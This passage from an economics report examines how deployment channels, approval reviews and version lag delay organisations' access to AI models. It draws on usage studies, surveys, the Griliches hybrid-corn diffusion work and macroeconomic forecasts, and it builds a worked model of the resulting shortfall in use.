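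Health care also has strict privacy rules, but 27.6% of health care and social assistance firms used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all firms. Within the sector, nursing homes and other residential care firms used AI at about half the rate of outpatient providers such as doctors' offices. The same federal privacy law covers many firms in both groups, so something else probably explains most of that difference, such as the amount of paperwork or the money available for new software.

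### Firms that share a channel

Surveys that count users provide little information about depth of use, so OpenAI's usage records are valuable. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. They recorded each organisation's weekly messages, active users and output tokens from adoption onward.

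The researchers used smaller samples for more detailed questions. To see which staff used ChatGPT, they examined 17.4 million messages from six months after adoption, drawn from 1,764 organisations with known industries and at least some known job titles. An automated system sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task. They also compared 417 US public companies that used the product with 11,784 that had no matching account.

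Total output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, they rose almost fourfold. If use in June 2025 is 1, total use grew by 6, and these organisations contributed about 3 of that. About half of the growth therefore came from organisations that already had the channel, and the rest came from new customers.

Use also accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, whether they had adopted the product two years or two months earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something beyond the normal growth that follows adoption affected customers broadly, but they don't identify it. If better models or new functions were responsible, the finding makes channels look more important, because an organisation whose channel delivered those improvements three months late would have missed three months of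 faster growth. But a newer model that writes longer answers would raise the number of tokens even if no more work got done.

Use varies a lot even within one organisation, where everyone has the same product. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. The most common uses were writing and other tasks that hardly depend on a connection to company systems.

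The public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the others. Adopters also tended to have spent more per employee on sales and administration by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have caused the spending. The researchers think such firms may be better at finding uses for AI, training staff and changing procedures. But the link between spending and adoption was weaker and not statistically significant when they left out technology companies and others that do a lot of research. The comparison also concerns one product rather than AI in general, so a company that used only Claude on Amazon Bedrock would count as a non-adopter.

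OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, the top tenth produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking. By June, the ratio was 8.3. According to OpenAI, both groups have access to the same models, so differences in release dates can't explain the gap.

Ranking firms by token use will always show a gap between the top firms and the rest, so the gap itself means little. Its growth is more interesting, and agents probably explain much of it. Until March, ChatGPT produced the overwhelming majority of enterprise tokens, but by June OpenAI's agent, Codex, produced 64% of them. Suppose every user produces one unit of text a month by chatting, and each person who also uses an agent adds 30. A firm where 2% of users have agents then averages 1.6 units per user, while a firm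 where 40% have them averages 13, about eight times as much, even though staff at both firms use the chatbot equally.

Some of the gap could still come from access. Among active users, 21% at the top firms used plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms. Plugins can connect an agent to company data and tools. Some typical firms may see no need for them, while at others the security department may not have approved them. The model's channel is open in both cases, but in a firm without approval, P(c) for the agent is still running.

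OpenAI has a conflict of interest. Three of its employees and two contractors it paid wrote *How Organizations Use AI*. The company sells more when businesses believe their competitors are pulling ahead, and it has little reason to dwell on customers it couldn't serve. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and the growth figures show changes in use but not its absolute level. OpenAI's data are still hard to replace, since surveys rely on people's memories. The finding that customers with the same product use it very differently is also less likely to flatter the company than the growth figures are.

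### Workers in Europe and the US

GovAI's researchers found that developers seldom held their best text models back from Europe. The main chatbots also cost about the same in Europe as in the US. If availability were the main obstacle, workers in the two regions should use AI at similar rates.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the US and six European countries for *Mind the Gap*, with about 5,000 responses per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. In the 2026 survey, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK.

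The researchers then estimated how much of the gap comes from differences in the mix of workers, jobs and firms. If office staff use AI more than other workers, for example, a country with more office staff will have a higher overall rate even if people in the same job use AI equally in both countries. Across both surveys, the gap between the US and the European countries averaged 10.9 percentage points. Differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%. Together with whether employers encouraged the use of AI, these differences accounted for nearly all of the gap.

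They also estimated how adoption varies with what an employer does:

| What the employer does | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, tools or training | 10% |
| Provides an AI tool only | 21% |
| Encourages use only | 47% |

In the survey, providing a tool is the closest equivalent to opening a channel. It is associated with adoption 11 percentage points higher, while encouragement is associated with adoption 37 points higher. Employers who buy licences without encouraging staff to use them seem to get much less use than those who tell staff to find a tool and try it.

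Bick and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and encouragement may partly be a proxy for access. A bank that has approved no AI tool is unlikely to urge its staff to use one. Once it approves a tool, managers may start encouraging use at the same time, and part of the channel's effect would then appear in the survey as an effect of encouragement. Encouragement may also follow from usefulness, because firms promote AI where it already works.

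Differences in AI adoption within the EU are harder to attribute to deployment channels. In early 2025, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used some kind of AI, including older types such as image recognition, compared with fewer than 10% in Greece, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania. EU data protection law applies in all seven countries, and a model released across the EU normally reaches them at the same time. AI works less well in some languages than in others, which may explain part of the gap, but richer countries have also adopted many earlier technologies first.

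The transatlantic comparison is weaker evidence about how much workers use AI than about whether they use it. American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. But the study breaks down only the gap in whether workers use AI at all. A worker with a free chatbot counts as a user, so if a German company waits for a European data zone before connecting an agent to its records, the delay might show up only in hours. Channels could therefore matter more for hours than for adoption, but the study doesn't test this.

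### Employees who don't wait

When the official channel is closed, some employees use a personal account. In the detailed Census survey, 22.6% of US firms reported that employees used AI for work tasks, while 17.9% reported using it in a business function. The difference is an unreliable measure of unofficial use. The question about employees covered six months and the question about firms only two weeks, so a firm that tried AI once in October could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Managers also can't report use that employees hide from them.

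In the worker survey by Bick and colleagues, an estimated 10% of workers used AI even with no encouragement, tools or training from their employer. Some of them will have had permission to use a free chatbot. Allen doubts that unofficial use is still a major reason why surveys of workers and firms disagree, because executives now report such high adoption themselves. That seems right for the US as a whole, but we can infer little from it about unofficial use in a hospital where the official tool is still under review.

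Unofficial use makes the official delay an overestimate of what an organisation loses. Let W be the number of days between a model's release and the organisation's official access date, u the share of eventual users who use personal accounts in the meantime, and h the fraction of the official tool's value that they get from them. Then

effective delay = W × (1 − u × h).

Suppose official approval takes 180 days, and in the meantime 40% of eventual users have personal accounts that give them half the value of official access. The effective delay is then 180 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 144 days. Dating adoption from official approval overstates this delay by 36 days, while dating it from the first personal account may show no delay at all, an error of 144 days.

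The size of h depends on the task. A personal account may be nearly as good as an official one for polishing a speech, but it is useless for an agent that needs a login to the payroll system. u × h should be close to zero for work that has to stay on a classified network with no link to the internet.

Official records can also overstate how much new use begins when a channel opens. If 1,000 employees start using a company account in its first month and 400 of them had been using personal accounts, only 600 are new users. The ChatGPT Enterprise study excludes personal accounts, so some of the growth from new customers may be existing use that moved to an official account.

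### How to measure a channel's effect

Measuring a channel's effect requires a change in access that is unrelated to how keen an organisation is on AI. Cloud providers may create such a change when they release a model in different regions at different times.

Suppose a model opens in one region in March and another in September. The method described earlier for AWS and Azure customers also works here. The estimated effect by August is the first region's gain in AI use minus the second's. This estimate is believable only if AI use was growing at similar rates in the two regions before March. Providers may well open first where they expect the most demand, and use there might have grown faster anyway.

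Researchers can check for this by looking at whether a region's firms were pulling ahead before its channel opened. If they were, researchers couldn't attribute that lead to the channel. Bick and colleagues run a similar check in a separate analysis of productivity in Europe. They find that industries with high AI use in 2025 grew faster from 2022 to 2024, but not clearly faster from 2015 to 2019, before today's AI was available.

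The September opening is better compared with regions where the model is still unavailable, or has been available for years, than with the first region, which opened in March. Use in the first region may still be rising because of that opening, in which case it no longer shows what would happen without a change. If the March opening added another 3 points there over the same months, a September opening that truly added 6 points would appear to add only 3.

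A researcher could also compare customers of the same cloud. When OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock, firms tied to AWS gained access to them through their existing cloud, while AWS customers with an Azure account could already use them there. Both groups saw the same AWS advertising and price changes, so comparing them removes some of the differences between AWS and Azure customers. The researcher should again count use of any developer's models, including through personal accounts.

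Sudden withdrawals are useful for studying the effects of delay because customers don't choose the date. The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a limited test, since customers had used the model for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's other models. The withdrawal of a longer-established model would be a better test. Researchers could compare its heavy users with similar firms that relied on a competitor, and measure finished work such as software releases or resolved customer complaints. Even then, losing a tool that staff have built their routines around may do more damage than receiving it late, so a withdrawal could overstate the harm from an ordinary channel delay.

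Small effects also need very large samples. With n firms in each of two groups, different firms surveyed before and after, and a share p that uses AI, the standard error of the estimated effect is about

2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If p is 30% and n is 2,000, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a real effect of 2 points could not reliably be distinguished from chance. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 16,500 firms per group in each period. The Census Bureau receives about 20,000 survey responses every two weeks, so combining a few rounds would be enough if it also recorded each firm's main cloud provider. Following the same firms over time would reduce the number needed.

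Experiments with individual workers avoid many of these problems because researchers assign access at random. In trials reviewed by Bick and colleagues, which covered nearly 5,000 software developers at three large companies, those with access to an AI tool completed 26% more tasks. The results show that access can be valuable to people whose employer is ready for it. However, the trials don't measure how long the employer took to get ready, and they compare having an AI tool with having none. A company waiting for a new model usually still has the old one, so it loses only the new model's improvement over the old.

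### Where channels bind

Faster channels would have little effect on the many firms that see no use for AI or that have a chatbot but rarely use it. These two groups make up most of the adoption gap, and the models they would start with are already available from a developer's website. Forecasters can therefore treat channels as a minor influence on how many firms will use AI next year.

Channels matter far more to an organisation that has a task ready for a new model and can get the model through only one channel. An intelligence agency may have trained analysts, clean data and a budget, and still have to wait until somebody installs the model on its classified network. A bank that has already connected agents to its client files may likewise have to wait for a European data zone or a missing agent function, and that wait can delay its next improvement by almost as long.

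Such organisations may be few and still account for much of the use of AI. If nine of ten equally sized firms have typical use and the tenth produces 8.3 times as many tokens per user, the tenth accounts for 48% of the total (8.3 of 17.3 units). A delay that affects only this firm would therefore affect almost half of all use. OpenAI's heavy users already have a fast channel, so the number of organisations on slower channels that would use AI as heavily if they could can't be estimated from its data.

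## How forecasts of economic impact treat delay

Economists ran into the problem of late access long before AI, when they studied corn seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined why farmers in Iowa had switched to hybrid seed so much earlier than farmers in Georgia. Hybrid corn, a cross of inbred lines, yields about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. But a hybrid that does well in Iowa may fail in Georgia, where the growing season, insects and plant diseases are different, so breeders had to develop hybrids for each area separately. Good ones reached the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. A Georgia farmer who planted no hybrids in 1940 may have been willing to, but had no suitable seed to buy.

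### Starting date, speed and ceiling

For each of 31 states, Griliches fitted a logistic curve, a common form of diffusion curve, to the share of corn land planted with hybrids:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the share in year t. It grows by b × P × (K − P) / K a year, so adoption is slow at first, fastest halfway to the ceiling K, and slow again near the ceiling.

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. In western Kansas and Nebraska, the ceiling was well below 100% because yields were so low that hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land. The speed of adoption is b. If b is 1, adoption takes four years to rise from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and if b is 0.5, it takes eight.

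The starting date is harder to define because the curve never reaches zero. Griliches used the date at which P reaches 10% of K. At that point P / (K − P) is 0.1 / 0.9, whose natural logarithm is −2.2, so the starting date is −(2.2 + a) / b. Changing a shifts the curve in time without altering its shape.

| State | Starting date | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
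| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940.1 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1943.6 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1947.9 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

On these curves, Iowa reached 90% of its ceiling in about 1940 and Georgia nearly 17 years later. Georgia's later start accounts for about 12 of those years, and slower acceptance for the other four or five. Someone who compared the two states only in 1950, when the curves put Iowa at almost 100% and Georgia at 19%, could easily have attributed the whole gap to slower acceptance by Georgia's farmers.

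Griliches had good reasons to treat the starting date as mostly a matter of supply. He used records of yield tests to work out when hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in each area. Ranking the areas by that year gave almost the same order as ranking them by the 10% date (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). On average, farmers reached 10% about two years after a good hybrid existed.

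The seed companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They went first to the areas with the most corn, where selling was cheap. In the Corn Belt, salesmen called on individual farmers, which would have cost too much in the South, where many farms were small and isolated. Public research could make hybrid corn available earlier. Minnesota's and Wisconsin's agricultural stations began breeding early, and the North got hybrids sooner than its corn acreage alone would suggest.

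Demand mostly determined how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn. According to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), seed supply seldom limited them after the first few years. Because hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, farmers with high yields gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. Hardly any farmers planted their whole farm with hybrids on the first try, so depth of use lagged behind adoption, much as it does with AI.

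The separation isn't perfect. The 10% date depends on farmers as well as seed companies, so it comes later where farmers hesitate, even if the seed arrived on time. A rank correlation can miss these extra years because it compares only the order of the areas. Suppliers also respond to expected demand, both for corn seed and for cloud regions, so a late start can be a sign of weak demand.

The curve also has a fixed speed and ceiling, even though the technology keeps improving. In the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) was "not entirely happy" with a curve in which adoption depends only on time. In an appendix to his 1957 thesis, he had tried an alternative in which better hybrids and cheaper seed drive adoption. The problem is more serious for AI, because new models every few months can raise the ceiling by making AI useful for work it couldn't do before. Organisations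 on a slow channel get those models later, so their ceiling also rises later.

### Acemoglu's ten-year horizon

Forecasts of AI's economic impact often start from exposure, a measure of how much of each job AI could do or help with. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that such measures cover only technical feasibility and leave out the legal, economic and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is. Forecasters therefore have to add an assumption about adoption.

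The economist Daron Acemoglu does this with a single fraction in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years:

gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%.

Any allowance for delay is in the 0.23, the fraction of exposed work that firms are assumed to automate within the decade. If they automated all of it, the gain would be about 2.9%, so this assumption cuts the estimate by more than three-quarters. The fraction comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated what share of vision work, measured by wages, firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. It therefore mainly measures cost. A task that is profitable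 to automate may still wait two years for a security review. Automating another task may be unprofitable if a firm has to build its own vision system, but become profitable once the firm can rent a general model by the token.

The cost saving comes from experiments in which workers already had the tool. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments. They take the smaller gains as a sign of problems with implementation and integration. A forecast that applies experimental savings to whole firms leaves out some of those problems.

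Acemoglu's formula gives a total for the end of the decade but doesn't show when the gains occur. The 0.66% could arrive evenly or almost entirely in the last two years. The formula also has no term for access, so a bank with same-day access and an air-gapped laboratory are counted in the same national average.

### GATE's frictions are in factories

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, simulates a world economy that invests in chips and research, trains better AI models and uses them to automate work. People can change the assumptions in an online version.

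In this model, the amount of task i that the economy performs is

Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ if AI can do the task, and Tᵢ = Lᵢ if it can't,

where L is human labour and N is the number of "digital workers", or AI systems doing the job of a person. As soon as a frontier model can do a task, digital workers can start on it everywhere, limited only by the supply of computing power. The researchers also assume that frontier models carry out all automated work. Version lag is therefore zero by construction.

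The main friction is the cost of expanding quickly. To add an amount x to a capital stock K, the economy has to spend

x + c × x² / (2K),

where c is measured in years and roughly corresponds to the time in which the stock can double without serious extra cost. Suppose K is 100 and c is 2. Adding 10 in a year costs 11, but adding 50 costs 75. Computing hardware has a similar penalty. These costs slow down everyone at once, as a worldwide shortage of memory chips does. They can't represent a ministry that has to wait 62 days for a model that the software firm next door already uses.

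Organisations can't have different access dates in *GATE* because one imaginary planner makes all the decisions for the economy. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out AI companies' decisions to withhold or speed up deployment, and suggest adding rules that restrict automation in some occupations, such as law. They also leave out AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make the forecast too low. For a question about channels, *GATE* is best read as a forecast of what would happen if AI spread instantly within organisations.

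### The productivity J-curve

Even an organisation with immediate access may get little from AI at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology has to redesign its work, train people and build software around it. Statisticians count the wages and other costs of doing this but miss much of what it creates, because a better procedure is harder to record than a new machine. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first and overshoots it later. In simplified form,

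true growth = measured growth + s × growth of unrecorded investment − r × growth of the unrecorded capital stock,

where s is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and r is the share of income that comes from the stock it has built up.

Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year reorganising the firm around AI. Output falls to 95, and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm has been building something valuable. The next year all 100 do ordinary work and produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 14%, partly because of the previous year's reorganisation.

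The equation does not fix the length of the delay. The dip lasts as long as new unrecorded investment outweighs the returns from earlier investment of this kind. The main estimate is for computer hardware and software rather than AI. Counting the unrecorded investment that went with that hardware and software raises the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

These forecasts don't model access, but a deployment channel that delivers a model late would prolong the initial dip in productivity. Many organisations clean their data and train staff before the model arrives, so they have already paid for the preparation when the wait begins. Each month of delay then postpones the return on that spending.

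It is hard to tell whether firms are in such a dip now. In *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026), a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said that AI had not affected labour productivity over the past three years, but on average they expected it to add 1.4% over the next three. Executives whose firms were in the dip of a J-curve would give these answers, but so would executives who used AI for an hour or two a week and were optimistic about it. US employees, who were asked a similar question, expected a gain of 0.9%, compared with 2.3% among US executives.

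### National forecasts and countries that catch up

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, expects the adoption of generative AI to help support growth in 2027 and 2028 (CBO, 2026). The think tank AEI reports that CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to its forecast of productivity growth between 2026 and 2036 to account for AI. That comes to about 1% over ten years, which matches the figure in Fortune (2026) for how much AI will raise US output by 2036.

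CBO links the faster growth to wider adoption, so its figure already includes some delay. But economists can't distinguish late access from slow acceptance or a small benefit using a single national figure. If the boost started a year later and otherwise stayed the same, output in 2036 would be about 0.9% higher instead of 1%, the same result as if AI arrived on time but was a tenth less useful.

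Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do include access in their forecast. Their model scales each region's productivity gain by its exposure to AI, its preparedness and its access, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

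Scaling a gain and delaying it have different effects. If poor access cuts a region's gain from 2% to 1%, the region never gets the other 1% unless its access improves. If the region instead gets the technology two years late, it has no gain at first and the full 2% later. In Griliches's terms, scaling lowers the ceiling, while most channel delays move the starting date. The IMF approach therefore suits a country that can't buy advanced chips at all better than it suits a European bank waiting for a regional data zone. It also compares large regions, so it can't represent differences between neighbouring firms that use different clouds.

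An equation with a real lag appears in a simulation study by Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*. Tritsaris imagines a country that has no AI infrastructure of its own and uses foreign language models through a web interface. Its effective technology level, A, moves towards the frontier, F:

change in A per year = ρ × T × (F − A).

T stands for openness to trade, foreign investment or the country's ability to absorb technology, and ρ is the speed of diffusion. The country closes a fraction of its remaining gap in each period, so it catches up more slowly as the gap narrows. If ρ × T is 0.5 a year and the frontier does not move, 61% of the gap remains after one year and 37% after two.

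The AI frontier keeps moving, and if it rises steadily, the country's lag settles at 1 / (ρ × T) years, which is two years in this example. To reproduce the agency's four-month version lag from the earlier example, ρ × T would have to be 3. Tritsaris gives no value for ρ and offers the equation only as a possible extension, so the paper provides a method but no estimate. Setting ρ = 0 stops the country from catching up at all, although Tritsaris describes it as eliminating the effect. To remove the delay, ρ has to be very large.

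The smooth curve describes a country with thousands of organisations reasonably well. It fits a single organisation badly, because an air-gapped site gets none of a new model's benefits until installation, when it can get the whole model at once.

### Will AI speed up its own adoption?

Forecasters must choose a speed or a time horizon for each of these equations, and people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about that choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes "economic skeptics", who may expect very capable AI soon but think it will transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. The paper cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the reasons behind this view.

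In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, and that safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly, however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to electricity, which took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

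Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposite case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that today's models need a lot of tedious work to fit them into a company, but that a sufficiently capable agent could join like a new remote employee, read the documentation, use the existing software and ask colleagues when it gets stuck. The company would then hardly need to reorganise, and much of the delay in adopting earlier technologies would disappear. Dario Amodei takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects laws, human habits and the speed of the physical world to hold AI back at first, and AI to find ways around many of these limits over time.

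Past adoption doesn't settle the dispute. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, but starting to use a chatbot requires almost none of the changes that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

Expert surveys do not measure diffusion delay either, though they can seem to. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone also requires economic deployment, which would imply a diffusion delay of 69 years. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so the gap mostly shows the effect of question wording.

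It is more useful to look at the obstacles one by one.

| Obstacle | What an AI agent could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Write and test connections, adapt prompts, clean data | Getting permission to enter the systems |
| Paperwork | Fill in security questionnaires, draft contracts, collect evidence | Reviewers' questions and decisions |
| Legal authority | Prepare the application | The decision of an official who answers for the risk |
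| Hardware delivery | Compare suppliers, plan the installation | Manufacturing, shipping and wiring |

Suppose a project takes 12 months, with five for integration, two for paperwork, three for an official's decision and two for a server, one after the other. If agents do the integration and paperwork ten times as fast, those seven months shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 5.7 months. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't bring it below five. In general,

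new duration = U + S / k,

where S is the time that agents can shorten, k is how many times faster they make it, and U is everything else. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a software firm, where U may be close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's is strongest for a hospital or a ministry.

The formula overstates the saving for two reasons. Before an agent can connect a model to the payroll system, it needs access to that system, so it has to pass much of the same review as the model. Faster paperwork can also shift the delay to the reviewers. If an office can assess 10 applications a month and agents help suppliers submit 20, the backlog grows by 10 a month until the office hires people or lets its reviewers use agents too.

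U could also shrink. Governments can change the law, and FedRAMP's newer track already replaces some human review with automated checks. Competition from new companies designed around AI could also avoid some delay, because these companies have no old software to connect and no staff to retrain. But a new insurer still needs a licence, a new data centre still needs chips, and no agent, however capable, could have lifted the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5.

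Organisations' records could help settle the dispute over whether agents remove obstacles to deployment. If agents do, the time from a model's arrival to its first use in live work should fall with each generation, and fall most where integration used to take longest. Researchers would have to compare organisations deploying AI for the first time, because a second approval is usually faster even without help from AI.

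## Putting channels into a forecast

A forecast can give neighbouring firms different starting dates if it divides the economy into groups by the fastest channel open to each. A simple model does this in one line:

impact(t) = sum over groups of w × K × F(t − a) × v(t − L)

Here, t is the number of months since the release of the first useful AI model. The forecasting model is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has fitted it to data and most of its inputs are assumptions.

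| Term | Meaning | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| w | The group's share of the output that AI could affect | Exposure studies and national accounts |
| K | Ceiling on the group's depth of use, where 1 is full use | Usage records and lists of missing functions |
| F | Diffusion curve, starting when the group gets access | Adoption data that start at each organisation's access date |
| a | Access date, in months | Release dates by channel plus approval times |
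| v | Value of the newest models at a given time | Experiments that compare older and newer models |
| L | Version lag, in months | Release dates by channel and refresh schedules |

### Where the values could come from

The shares, w, add up to 100%. They should divide the economy by type of work rather than by organisation. A bank's marketing team may use a developer's website while staff who handle client files wait for the model to become available in a European data zone, so part of the bank's output belongs in a fast group and part in a slower one.

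Exposure studies can show roughly how much output AI could affect. In *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), exposure alone accounts for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use and 81% in ChatGPT use. Richer countries have more office work and also tend to adopt technologies early, so some of this may reflect wealth. A bigger problem is that no national statistics record which channel a piece of work depends on. Developers' sales figures can't supply this information, because an organisation still waiting for a channel has bought nothing through it.

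The ceiling K is hard to observe while use is still growing. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's estimate that, of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil, about half a million used generative AI almost every day. The 1.7 million figure is evidence about F, and the half million is evidence about depth of use in September 2026, but not about its eventual level. Even the user count is uncertain. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports another official's figure from the same week, which can't be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the site. The lower number may have been out of date, since the site had almost reached it in early July.

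K also depends on an organisation's size. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, larger ones used it less per employee. Ministries and big banks, which often depend on slow channels, may therefore have a lower K even if their channel offers every function.

For F, the worked example uses

F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/36),

with F at zero before access. About 2.7% of the remaining potential users adopt each month, so half have adopted after 25 months and 63% after 36. Unlike the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, this one has no slow beginning, so it probably makes early adoption look too fast. The 36 months are an assumption, and there is little to replace them with. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes the literature on AI diffusion as "surprisingly underdeveloped" and lists only a few quantitative models, most of them for narrow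 settings. One study of a US university found that AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks. At that speed the 36 months would shrink to about 15, but a university is a poor guide to a whole economy.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment that provides a starting point for v. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by 8%. People without AI took about 25 minutes. If the newest model cuts this to 15 minutes, it saves 10. With a model one year older, the task would take 15 / 0.92 = 16.3 minutes, which saves 8.7. The value of the models, measured as time saved, then grows by about 15% a year.

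The 8% figure could be too high or too low. Merali's analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may reflect the benefit of having any AI at all. But the quality of the models' own output improved with scale, while the quality of the work people did with them did not, so the value of newer models may grow faster for organisations that let agents work alone than for those whose staff use a chatbot.

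### A worked example

Suppose that organisations producing 70% of the affected output get access immediately, those producing another 20% get it after nine months, and those producing the last 10% get it after 24 months. The fast group might be firms that can use a developer's own service or a large commercial cloud. The middle group might need a regional data zone or a long security review, and the slow group might work on isolated networks. To begin with, K and v are 1 for everyone and there is no version lag.

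At month 12, the fast group has reached F(12) = 28.3%. The middle group has had access for three months and has reached F(3) = 8.0%. The slow group hasn't started. Total adoption is 0.7 × 28.3% + 0.2 × 8.0% = 21.4%.

| Month | Fast group | Middle group | Slow group | Total | With immediate access for all | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.3% | 8.0% | 0% | 21.4% | 28.3% | 24% |
| 36 | 63.2% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 9% |
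| 60 | 81.1% | 75.7% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 3.5% |

The shortfall shrinks because all three groups approach the same ceiling, and the late ones have more room left to grow. A forecaster interested only in month 60 could reasonably ignore channels, but the use missed earlier is not made up later, so total use over the 60 months is 10% lower than with immediate access.

The group that causes most of the shortfall also changes over time. At month 12, the middle group causes 59% of it, despite having a much shorter delay, because it is twice as large as the slow group. By month 60, the slow group causes 63%. Better access to European data zones would therefore reduce the shortfall more at month 12, while faster delivery to isolated networks would reduce it more at month 60.

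The forecast still has to convert these percentages into output. If Acemoglu's 0.66% is the eventual gain in productivity, the model gives 0.38% at month 36, compared with 0.42% with immediate access. Merali estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years, using a version of Acemoglu's framework in which AI models keep improving. Choosing between those two estimates changes the forecast 30-fold, while the channel delays change it by 9%. The forecast should include channels, but a forecaster with limited time should work on v first.

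### Version lag and missing functions

The slower groups may also have older models and fewer functions once they get access. Suppose the version lag is four months in the middle group, as at the government agency in the earlier example, and seven and a half months in the slow group, as at the air-gapped site. Suppose also that the value of the newest models grows by 15% a year, and that missing functions limit K to 0.8 in the middle group and 0.6 in the slow group.

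| Shortfall compared with immediate, full access | Month 12 | Month 36 | Month 60 | Month 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start only | 24.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Late start and version lag | 24.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Late start, version lag and missing functions | 25.7% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 9.6% |

In the first year, almost the whole shortfall comes from the late start. After ten years, the late start hardly matters, but the missing functions still account for a shortfall of more than seven percentage points. A lower K limits a group's use for as long as the functions are missing.

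A ministry might have to choose between a limited channel today, with K at 0.6, and a complete one in 24 months. If F is as above and models don't improve, monthly use through the complete channel would overtake use through the limited one after 44 months. Cumulative use would take about seven years to catch up, or less if models keep improving, because later months would then count for more. So the limited channel is a good choice if the ministry expects to fill its gaps within a few years, but not if they will last a decade.

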